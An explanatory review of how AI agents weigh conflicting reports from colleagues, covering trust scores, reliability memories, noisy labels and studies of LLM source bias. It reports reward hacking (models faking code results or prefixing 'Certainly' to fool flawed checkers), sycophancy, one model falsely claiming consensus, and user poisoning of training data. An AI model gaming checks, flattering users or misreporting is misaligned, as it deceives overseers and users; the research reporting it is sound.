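The agent can also choose which question to ask. Manino and colleagues' method next asked about the item it was least sure of, which greatly reduced mistakes on simulated answers compared with spreading the answers evenly. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) has the same goal for medical cases that arrive one at a time, and also aims for a system that can start with a new group of experts with no prior knowledge of them.

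Whether to test someone depends on how often the agent will use the result. Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time, and a new colleague is equally likely to be right 95% or 65% of the time. Finding out which takes about 20 gold questions. If the colleague is right 95% of the time, asking them instead of Ann prevents five mistakes per 100 questions. Over the next 200 questions, the test therefore has a 50% chance of preventing ten mistakes, or five on average, so it is worthwhile if one mistake does more harm than four interruptions. Over the next 20 questions, it prevents only half a mistake on average, and the agent should just ask Ann.

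The agent rarely needs precise scores to decide whom to believe. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025), whose method assigns people to items by their estimated reliability, notes that the assignments depend mostly on who is more reliable than whom. A gold question is therefore most useful when the result could change a decision. With a record of 9 right and 1 wrong, Ann will outvote Ben and Cal whether her next answer is right or wrong. With 9 right and 4 wrong, she is level with them, and one more answer settles whom the agent believes. The agent can often get that answer without interrupting anyone, by waiting for a meeting where the team will open the door anyway.

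## How language-model agents handle conflicting people

The agents described so far follow written rules, such as adding up log-odds weights or lowering a score after a mistake. Many office agents now run on a large language model, a program that learned from vast amounts of text to continue a conversation. The designer can put Ann's, Ben's and Cal's answers into the prompt (the text that the model receives) and ask whether the room is booked, but nothing in the program states how much each person's word should count. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) contrasts this with older systems for combining sensor readings and people's reports. In those systems, engineers chose the weight of each source or fitted it to data, whereas in a language model, how much each source counts is a by-product of training.

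*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* explains that the data used to train language models normally has one user per conversation. When three colleagues write to the same agent, its software usually joins their messages into one block of text, with a name before each. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out which answers the model will favour.

### Repeated claims

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, company or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because the facts were invented, no model could have learned the answer in training. The researchers recorded the probability a model gave each version when neither table had a source, then attributed the tables to different sources and measured how much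 the probabilities changed. They showed every pair in both orders, since an option's position often affects whether a model chooses it.

All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one without. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Models also tended to favour sources with a larger circulation or more followers, but academic titles, age and gender made little difference. These preferences are reasonable for choosing between strangers, but in an office they might lead a model to believe a notice from the facilities department over Ann, who can see the door.

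Repetition could reverse these preferences. The researchers set one government table against a conflicting claim from social media, the type of source that the models favoured least, and presented that claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different accounts | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points |
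| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 points |

The models responded mostly to how often the claim appeared, not how many sources supported it. If Ben writes "it's free" in the group chat and again by email, his claim may count for nearly as much as separate messages from Ben and Cal. But if the agent's notes read "Ben and Cal say it's free", Cal's support may count for very little. Neither result is right if Ben and Cal checked independently. An agent can avoid both errors by having ordinary code count the people behind each answer.

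Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect but in most cases didn't restore the original preferences. Most models also usually picked a side when "Can't be answered" was an option, even though they had too little information to know which table was right.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media. When an unattributed claim contradicted a government source, the training and a prompt to consider the sources together cut the effect of repeating the claim from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept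 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

This remedy has been tested on only one small model and one kind of tidy table. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicate would have worked just as well on those tables. But real messages repeat a claim in different words, and deleting repeats without checking their source could remove independent confirmation. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier and answered without reasoning first, so newer models may be less easily swayed.

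### Impossible statistics

A source can also gain influence by sounding rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat thread in which four sources estimated the same number, such as a company's customer retention rate. The sources were a senior figure, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third-party reference. One source disagreed with the others, and the researchers varied how it presented its claim. Each model then gave its own estimate.

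The researchers measured the dissenting source's influence as

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the other sources)

A score of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it adopted the dissenter's number. In one thread, the others put customer retention at about 82% and the dissenting analyst put it at 49%. A model that answered 55% would score (55 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.82.

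A bare claim from a lone dissenter had almost no influence on the models. A plausible description of how the dissenter had reached the number moved them most of the way towards that number, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. In the retention thread, for example, the dissenter reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, which would actually give an interval about four points wide. Technical jargon from the wrong field had hardly any effect, so the models responded to whether a method suited the subject but didn't check whether the numbers were consistent with the method.

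When asked for a statistical review of the retention claim by itself, every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the chat thread, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval only 12–29% of the time, and in roughly half to three quarters of those cases they still endorsed the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, called one interval suspicious but still decided to give the analyst's figure "significant weight". In the marketing example, the models mostly failed to recognise the problem at all, and none named the flaw more than 23% of the time even when reviewing the claim in isolation.

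Pradhan and Goley tried three prompts. A general instruction to think critically had no meaningful effect. The second told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third listed the exact checks that would expose the fake numbers, which a designer couldn't normally know in advance. This table shows the dissenter's influence before and after adding that checklist:

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics |
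|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

The checklist led three of the six models to give clearly less weight to impossible statistics, but those models also gave less weight to valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this "blanket skepticism", which seems too harsh. The gap in weight between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 gave impossible ones little more than half their former weight while hardly changing its treatment of valid ones. Still, the other three models gave impossible statistics about as much weight as before, or more.

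An office agent could instead review each colleague's message separately before comparing the answers. It would need to ask for a specific flaw, because all six models criticised every claim they saw in isolation, including the valid ones.

### Stating how reliable someone is

An agent that already has trust scores could put them in the prompt, for example "Ann is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cal 60%." *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that small models make poor use of such statements. The study gave models four-choice exam questions with a hint from a professor, a friend or a dog, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". The professor's hint had the most influence, but the friend's and the dog's had nearly the same effect. In the two models studied most closely, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, the dog's hint raised the log-odds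 of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average, which is enough to raise an answer's probability from 25% to 71%.

The researchers then described the source as a predictor with a stated accuracy r. On a question with four answers, if the predictor's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by ln(3r/(1 − r)). At 25% accuracy, the predictor is no better than chance, so the hint should have no effect. Below 25%, the hint should make the model less likely to choose the suggested answer.

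Both models moved towards the hint when its stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift in log-odds by 5.89, but it increased by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the hinted answer by about 0.44, enough to lift it from 25% to 34%. Both models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative evidence when the prompt stated it outright, but they didn't infer it from a low accuracy figure.

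These models have only a few billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed six mostly larger models a 20-week log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated how likely new claims were to be true, from 0 to 100. All six rated a new river forecast higher when the better forecaster made it, by 15.5 to 41.1 points. The gap should be 36 points if both outcomes are equally likely beforehand and the agent adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each villager's record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close, at 37.8, while GPT-5 gave the record only about half the weight it should have.

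The models also had to decide how much a villager's forecasting record should count on other subjects. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more credit than the other villager on claims about the natural causes of local events, such as whether goat pens had caused a summer fever. Llama-3.3-70B gave almost no extra credit. None of the six gave the better forecaster much extra credit on claims about spirits. Every model also trusted the better forecaster less on natural causes when that villager credited a river spirit for the forecasts instead of a measuring post, even though the record was the same. An office model shown Ann's record on meeting rooms might likewise trust her too much about the printers, or too little if she explains her knowledge oddly.

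### Deciding when to rely on a partner

An agent that knows how reliable someone is must still decide whether to act on their answer, check it or ask someone else. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026), another October study, tested such decisions in 324 scenarios about working with imperfect partners, each with three decisions in a row. The prompt stated how the partners behaved and what each action cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every stage. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios.

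Many of the mistakes were unnecessary checks. In 32 scenarios, the best first choice was to skip testing a partner, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 such tests, and 61 of these would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. This is the same mistake as giving Ann another gold question when she would outvote Ben and Cal whether or not she got it right.

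Some models also passed up chances to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, the agent could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended or rely on one adviser alone. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 against 1.860), but the agent would learn only whether at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser would show whether that adviser was right, which lowered the expected cost of the whole task from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reserved both routes. Across 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, Haiku chose the option with the lower immediate cost every time and Sonnet did so 14 times.

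Better information about the partners didn't reliably help. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would calculate from the evidence. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. A designer who adds trust scores to a prompt should count the decisions that get worse as well as those that improve.

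### When the user contradicts the evidence

Sometimes one of the conflicting sources is the person the agent works for. Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, a behavior called sycophancy. Zhang and colleagues cite research that links it partly to training on human preferences, since people often reward agreement.

Researchers tested four models on 576 conflicts between a user's statement and sensor data. For example, a smartwatch records movements typical of walking while its wearer claims to be sitting at a desk. When the sensor evidence was a list of raw numbers, the models followed the user in 89–100% of cases, and a larger model was no safer than a smaller one. The bias toward the user weakened when the sensor evidence was in a form the models could interpret more easily.

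Deference is therefore only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that the raw sensor numbers barely affected the parts of a model's internal state that determine its answer, so they did little to offset the user's sentence. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal processing to reduce the user's influence, accuracy on the movement tasks rose from at most 1.6% to 22–28%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models no longer always followed the user, but they still couldn't read the sensor well.

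The users in these experiments made their claim only once. The results on repeated claims suggest that an insistent user could give a claim more influence by repeating it, although those claims came from documents rather than from someone arguing with the model.

The tendency can affect what an agent does as well as what it says. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks involving tools and a simulated user. In some tasks, the user made a false claim. For example, one user said that sushi came from Korea and asked for the import tariff, and most models calculated the tariff for Korea. In others, a customer's email address matched an account but the name didn't, or an old contact record conflicted with a newer one. To succeed, the model had to notice the conflict and avoid exposing or changing protected data.

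No model was reliable on all three kinds of task. Gemini 3 Flash was the best at handling conflicting contact records, with 80% success, but the worst at correcting users' false facts, with 7%. MiniMax-M3 was the best at correcting false facts, with 68%, but succeeded on only 38% of the mismatched accounts. A designer can't assume that a model that handles conflicting records well will also correct a mistaken user.

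### Agents that serve several people

An agent with several users also has to decide whose instructions to follow. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tested 26 models on this by giving each simulated user a job and a level of authority. In one case, a chief executive orders a halt to new model development while an engineer asks to continue it. Under the stated rule, the instruction from the person with more authority takes priority unless it conflicts with the overall goal.

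Models carried out the accepted instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 94% to 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 94% to 91% for GLM-5.3, the best model overall. In the scheduling test, GLM-5.3 arranged a valid meeting in 85% of cases when participants gave all their constraints at once, but in 75% when they revealed them gradually. Llama-3-70B declared that everyone had agreed when one participant had reported a conflict.

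These tests had clear rules about authority, and they measured whether the agent obeyed the right person, not whether it believed the right answer. An office agent needs to treat obedience and belief separately. The chief executive can order the team to use the small meeting room, but a receptionist who has just looked inside is a better source on whether it is free. An agent that decided whom to believe by rank would trust the chief executive over the receptionist even on that question.

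An agent that consults several people may also leak information to one colleague that should stay with another. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 protected private information 99.7% of the time in the first round of conversation and 91.1% by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked, but it met only about 60% of legitimate requests.

### Memories of who was right

A reliability memory is a record of how often each source has been right, which an agent consults and updates. A simple version counts each source's right and wrong answers for a Beta update. Two systems from 2026 also give more weight to a source's record on similar questions and use the result to guide a language model.

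The first is Σ-Mem, by Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*. It represents each question as a list of numbers, φ, scaled to length 1, so that similar questions have similar lists. For each adviser, it keeps a square table of numbers, M, which starts at zero. Once the system learns whether the adviser was right (c = 1) or wrong (c = −1), it updates the table:

M ← γM + ηcφφᵀ

φφᵀ is the table of products of φ's entries, γ is slightly below 1 so that old evidence fades, and η sets the size of each step. The system scores the adviser on a new question ψ by calculating ψᵀMψ, so each past answer counts in proportion to the square of the similarity between its question and the new one. An answer to a question with similarity 0.5 counts a quarter as much as an answer to an identical question, and an answer to an unrelated question counts for nothing. Ann's correct answers about her own floor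 would therefore raise her score on questions about a room there, without anyone defining "floor" as a subject.

A second table records which advisers tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose Ann is right while Ben and Cal are wrong. Their scores are 1, −1 and −1, which average −1/3, so Ann is 4/3 above the average and the other two are 2/3 below it. The system multiplies these differences for each pair. Ben and Cal's entry rises by 4/9 of a step, and Ann's entries with each of them fall by 8/9. But if all three make the same mistake, every difference is zero, so the table records no evidence that they share a source.

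The system can use the scores to choose an adviser before anyone answers, to weight a vote, or to alter the language model's internal state as it judges each answer. Feng and colleagues tested it with three small language models as advisers, one strong in mathematics, one in answering questions from documents and one in programming. On six sets of questions outside those subjects, the weighted vote was right about 61% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a majority vote and 57.5% for the best single adviser.

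The gains were larger when the researchers changed which adviser was reliable. In the most extreme version, the memory raised the accuracy of a very small central model from 46% to 71%. But when half the history favoured one adviser and half favoured another, four of the five central models did worse with the memory than without it. Feng and colleagues say the memory accurately reflected ambiguous evidence. Even if it did, an agent with such an evenly split history would do better to give its memory less weight.

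Σ-Mem also improved as it received feedback on more of the questions. Without feedback, its stored evidence only fades, so Ann's good record would slowly disappear if nobody in the office reported whether she had been right.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

The second system, *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026), also records the agent's own accuracy, so that the agent can ignore its advisers when they are likely to do harm. It estimates the probability that each adviser is right from the adviser's record on similar questions and the content of the current answer. Everyone starts at 50%. Each checked answer moves the estimate, with larger moves when the system has less evidence, and the order of the evidence doesn't matter.

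In a stripped-down version with one adviser and one kind of question, R right answers and W wrong ones give an average score of

m = (R − W)/(R + W + 1)

The system converts this to a probability with Φ, the cumulative normal distribution:

p = Φ(m / √(1 + 1/(R + W + 1)))

Two right answers raise the estimate from 50% to 72%, and a wrong one then lowers it to 59%.

This formula pulls the estimates towards 50% even after many answers. Ann, who is right 90% of the time, would get an estimate of 79%. An adviser who is right only 10% of the time would get 21%, and one who is always wrong would never fall below 16%. The full system uses many more features of each question and answer, but it applies the same conversion. The advisers stay in the right order, so the distortion does little harm when the agent is choosing between them. It matters more when the agent needs to know whether the best adviser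 available is reliable.

The system makes that decision by comparing its own accuracy, κ, with the accuracy it expects from consulting:

expected accuracy = Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

T is the highest estimate among the advisers, ρ is the agent's accuracy with trustworthy advice, and δ is the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. The system learns ρ and δ from past results, which can partly correct for overestimates of T. Suppose the office agent is right 70% of the time alone and 90% with trustworthy advice, and bad advice lowers its accuracy to 20 percentage points below what it achieves alone. It should then consult an adviser only if T is at least 50%. If the agent's accuracy alone rises to 80%, the threshold rises to 67%.

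When the agent does consult, BaRe-Mem makes the language model pay less attention to the text of less reliable advisers. The researchers tested it with six AI advisers and replaced a growing share of their answers with fluent but wrong ones. These are the results for one central model, Qwen3-14B, on the harder tasks:

| Share of misleading answers | Model alone | Model reads all the advice | BaRe-Mem | Questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted |
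|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

Adjusting attention alone wasn't enough. A version that had to consult on every question eventually did worse than the model working alone, because ranking advisers doesn't help when they are all wrong. The full system stayed ahead throughout, although it still consulted on a fifth of the questions when almost all the advice was misleading.

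Both systems need access to the language model's internal workings, so a designer can't add them to a model that is available only as an online service. A simpler approach is to keep the history as text. Feng and colleagues list *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) among the methods that put past experience into the prompt, and Guan says it shows that models can adjust their trust in other agents based on past interactions. But the model has to draw the right conclusions from the text, as it had to with the river forecasts.

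### From AI advisers to colleagues

Researchers have tested these memories mostly with AI advisers, which are easier to learn about than people. The advisers answered every question, didn't get tired and kept the same abilities. After each checked question, the system found out which of them had been right. Ann, Ben and Cal may be out, not know the answer, or have moved desks since they last answered. They may also answer more cautiously, or stop answering, once they realise the agent is tracking their accuracy.

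The AI advisers also differed far more by subject than human colleagues probably would. One adviser in BaRe-Mem was right on 67% of mathematics problems but only 17% of questions about a passage of text, while another scored 57% and 86%. A memory that learns who is good at what can help a lot when the differences are that large.

The biggest obstacle is getting enough feedback. BaRe-Mem showed clear gains with feedback on fewer than 1% of its questions, but that was still up to about 170 checked questions. An office agent that learned the truth about one booking a week would need more than three years to collect that many. For most of that time, it would do better with simple counts pulled towards the group average and a weighted vote in ordinary code. The language model could still group answers that mean the same thing.

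## Keeping wrong answers out of what the agent learns

Once the office agent has stored enough labels, its designer can train a model on them. The model might predict from the calendar whether a room is booked, so the agent interrupts Ann, Ben and Cal less often. A wrong label can then worsen predictions about other rooms, because the model applies what it learned to rooms nobody has asked about.

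### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose some calendar entries are grey because the organiser hasn't sent the invitations yet, though the rooms are booked. The agent has labels for 100 of these entries. If its colleagues get 20 wrong at random, the other 80 labels are still "booked", and a model that learns the most common answer for grey entries will get them right. But if Ben and Cal both believe that grey means cancelled, they outvote Ann every time. All 100 labels are then "free", and the model learns a false rule because the data contains no correct labels for grey entries.

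The overall error rate is a poor guide to this danger. If one entry in twenty is grey, Ben and Cal's belief makes only 5% of all labels wrong, compared with 20% for random errors at the rate above. Yet a model trained on the set with fewer errors will send teams into occupied rooms whenever an entry is grey.

Collecting more labels helps only with random errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random error makes real relationships harder to detect, while systematic error can mislead even in large samples. People who rate language models' answers can share errors too. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rater who favours one model's answers regardless of quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026)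 argues that raters who work under similar conditions can be biased in the same direction on the same kinds of question, and that a model trained on their ratings will probably learn the bias.

Scattered errors weaken what the model learns without changing its direction. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of automated checkers, give a measure of how much signal remains:

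J = 1 − (share of wrong answers approved) − (share of right answers rejected)

If Ann checked the agent's work and rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones, J would be 0.8. For Ben, J would be 0.2, so the agent would learn about a quarter as fast. When J is zero, the agent learns nothing from the checks, and when J is negative, it learns the opposite of what it should.

A shared error can also be harmless if it leaves the order of the answers unchanged, as when every rater scores a little too generously. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), shifting all the ratings this way barely affected a model trained to score answers. Random labels did more damage, gradually lowering the model's score on a standard test from 0.80 with 25% random labels to 0.76 with 50%, 0.72 with 75%, and 0.53, close to guessing, when all the labels were random.

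### How much harm wrong labels do

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reversed some of these human labels at random and trained two small models on the result. GPT-5 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before this training. The figures show how often it preferred the trained model:

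| Model and task | Original labels | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

A figure of 50% would mean the training had achieved nothing. The original labels already contained mistakes, and Wang and colleagues put the usual share at 20% to 40%. If 20% were wrong at first, reversing 40% of the labels at random leaves 44% wrong. The models still improved a little, which shows how much scattered errors cancel each other out.

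Errors that a model can exploit are much more dangerous than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems using an automated checker that was deliberately flawed. When the checker made random mistakes, the models mostly learned more slowly but ended up nearly as accurate. When it approved any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and only 0.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and earned the reward whether or not its arithmetic was right. It stopped improving at 64.3%.

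The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A model that rarely triggers a flaw at first can come to rely on it once doing so earns reward. A colleague who approves any answer that sounds confident could create the same problem, although these experiments used programs as checkers.

Not every model tolerates random errors well, either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it scored after training with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of questions.

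### When thanks count as approval

An agent can also learn from how people react to its work. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with a very small language model that shopped for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The model scored 13 out of 100 at the start. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work with help from the user's comments, the score peaked at about 52, fell back to its starting level within two weeks, and averaged 5 after a year.

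Kongsilp then had a separate model read the users' reactions. In seven of the 20 runs that used one, the agent learned from at least one failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and the agent in that run had never learned anything. The first night's training contained at most six lessons, so a single bad one had a large influence. In a typical bad lesson, a shopper warmly thanked the agent for trying but left without the shoes.

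Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the lessons correlated at −0.81 with the final score. Some of this correlation is circular, as Kongsilp points out, because an agent that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The skill was also crude, since nearly all the agent learned was to complete the purchase. The first-night comparison is better evidence, because every run began at about the same level.

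Reading reactions more carefully can't help if the user doesn't know what happened. In a customer-service test, customers sincerely thanked the agent for booking changes it had got wrong, because they couldn't see the database. Four fifths of the lessons the agent accepted came from failures, and the larger of two models went from completing 23% of its test tasks to completing 4%. So the office agent should ask "Did you get into the room?" after the meeting, rather than "Was that helpful?" before it.

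### Trust that confirms itself

One wrong label narrows the gap between Ann's trust score and the others', and an error the others share can put them ahead of her. Suppose again that Ann has nine right out of ten checked answers, and Ben and Cal have six each. The next ten questions are all about grey entries. The agent can't check these answers, so it marks people right when they agree with the majority. Ben and Cal wrongly say "free" all ten times, while Ann correctly says "booked" each time.

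| | Before | After, scored by the majority | After, scored by the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/20 = 0.45 | 19/20 = 0.95 |
| Ben | 6/10 = 0.60 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 6/20 = 0.30 |
| Cal | 6/10 = 0.60 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 6/20 = 0.30 |

The mistake sustains itself after only two such questions. Ann then has 9 right out of 12, which gives her answer odds of 3 to 1. Ben and Cal have 8 out of 12, or odds of 2 to 1 each and 4 to 1 together, so they win even a weighted vote. After all ten questions, the agent is 95% sure that they are right whenever they contradict Ann, and it would store their answer under a rule that requires 95% certainty.

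The group's average score falls only from 0.70 to 0.68, although its true average has fallen to 0.52. *CrowdEval* (Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues, 2018) proves that scoring people against the majority can overstate their average accuracy but never understate it. The majority side always contains at least half the answers, so the method counts at least half of them as right.

Their analysis also shows how gold questions limit the damage. If a share r of the questions are gold and the majority is wrong on a share e of the rest, someone with accuracy a gets an average score of

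a − (1 − r) × e × (2a − 1)

Suppose the majority is wrong 30% of the time. Without gold questions, Ann would score 0.66 and Ben 0.54, so a 30-point gap in accuracy would become a 12-point gap in scores. If half the questions were gold, they would score 0.78 and 0.57. The formula assumes that a person's errors are unrelated to the majority's. Ben and Cal are wrong exactly when the majority is, so they score much higher than the formula predicts.

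The agent can expose the problem with a few gold questions about grey entries. It makes three bookings without sending invitations, so that the entries are grey, and asks about them. Ann gets all three right, and Ben and Cal get all three wrong. Someone who was right 80% of the time would get all three wrong only once in 125 tries. The agent can now discard the majority's verdicts and keep a separate score for grey entries, counting each person's earlier score as ten imaginary answers. Ann gets (3 + 9)/13, or 0.92, and the other two get (0 + 6)/13, or 0.46. The agent then believes Ann about grey entries and withdraws the ten labels.

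Twenty gold questions chosen at random would probably have missed this, since only about one would have concerned a grey entry.

### Careless, hostile and colluding responders

Ben and Cal are honestly mistaken. People can also answer carelessly, try to mislead the agent, or agree on a false answer in advance. Carelessness mostly produces scattered errors. A hostile responder can target the questions where a wrong answer does the most harm, and people who collude can form a majority.

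Qiu and colleagues studied the effect of malicious workers over 25 rounds of 20 yes/no questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. After the thirteenth round, about half the workers turned malicious. The majority's accuracy dropped sharply, and scoring by agreement could no longer track how many workers were bad. Their system, CrowdEval, asks more gold questions (ones with known answers) when the share of bad workers seems to be rising. For the same total pay, it cut the error in its reliability estimates by at least 59.1% when about half the workers were malicious. But the estimate that triggers the extra questions relies partly on agreement, so it tends to be too optimistic, and the researchers had to add a correction.

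An agent that gets only one answer per question can't check whether people agree. Dekel and Shamir designed a method for this case in *Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (2009). They had in mind search engines that learn from clicks, where a website's owner might pose as many users and click on the site's own links. The method trains a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. Only examples close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect its position. A hostile teacher's examples are often on the wrong side, so they have an unusually large influence on the boundary. The method limits each teacher's average influence to slightly above the overall average.

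The method allows hostile teachers to collude, but good teachers must supply most of the data, and items must be assigned to teachers at random. With 40 teachers, ten of them hostile, and 25 examples each, there is at least a 93% chance that the cap does not affect any good teacher. The method would fail on the grey entries, where Ben and Cal supply two thirds of the answers.

In *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, Wang, Muller and Sun ask how often a decision will be right no matter what dishonest sources report. In their model, honest people always give the right answer and dishonest people say whatever does the most harm. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are independently honest with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A majority vote is then right at least 79.2% of the time, and following Ann is right at least 90% of the time. These match the earlier figures because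 the worst a liar can do on a yes/no question is give the wrong answer.

Suppose Ben and Cal are either both honest or both lying together. The guarantee for majority vote falls to 60%, while following Ann still gives 90%. The best rule for independent sources is to pick the answer implied by the most probable set of honest people, but when sources may collude, finding the best rule is in general computationally intractable. No rule is right in every case. If Ann says "booked" and Ben and Cal say "free", the agent can't be right both when only Ann is honest and when only they are.

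### Learning from the public

Hostile users can quickly affect a deployed system, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in March 2016. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website said the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day, Tay was posting offensive messages on Twitter. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users and acknowledged that it had not prepared for this kind of abuse.

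Researchers at Meta later studied how a chatbot could learn from the public while ignoring such people. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a classifier on about 200 messages that users had labelled safe or unsafe. In most tests, half the users were simulated trolls. One filter trained a model on part of the data, predicted the remaining labels, and removed messages whose labels disagreed with the predictions. A stricter filter also removed everything from users who disagreed too often. The table shows the final classifier's error rate:

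| The other half of the users | No filter | Remove suspect messages | Also remove suspect users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, like the first half | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Often label carelessly | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Usually give the wrong label | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| Send only subtly unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

Judging users as well as messages helped most against people who usually gave the wrong label. But 46% of the messages that the stricter filter removed in that test were not the trolls' bad examples. Against the last group, filtering made the classifier worse than no filtering. These trolls were consistent with one another, so the model behind the filter probably learned their false rule and then removed correct labels that contradicted it. If the agent filtered its labels using a model trained on Ben and Cal's, it would remove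 Ann's in the same way.

Ju and colleagues also examined messages from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Crowd workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Methods that used each user's other messages were again better at finding the poor ones.

A few malicious ratings may be enough to corrupt a small model, although developers have often assumed that millions of honest ratings will outweigh them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated poisoning by a user who could only write to a model and rate its replies. When a tenth of 2,000 training examples came from this user, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal as much as 65% of the time on multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In programming tasks, it produced a known security flaw in 60% of its answers. Because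 a developer trains one model for everybody, such a change would reach every user.

The number of bad ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 bad ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there were none. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the bad ratings all push the model the same way, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and do little to cancel them.

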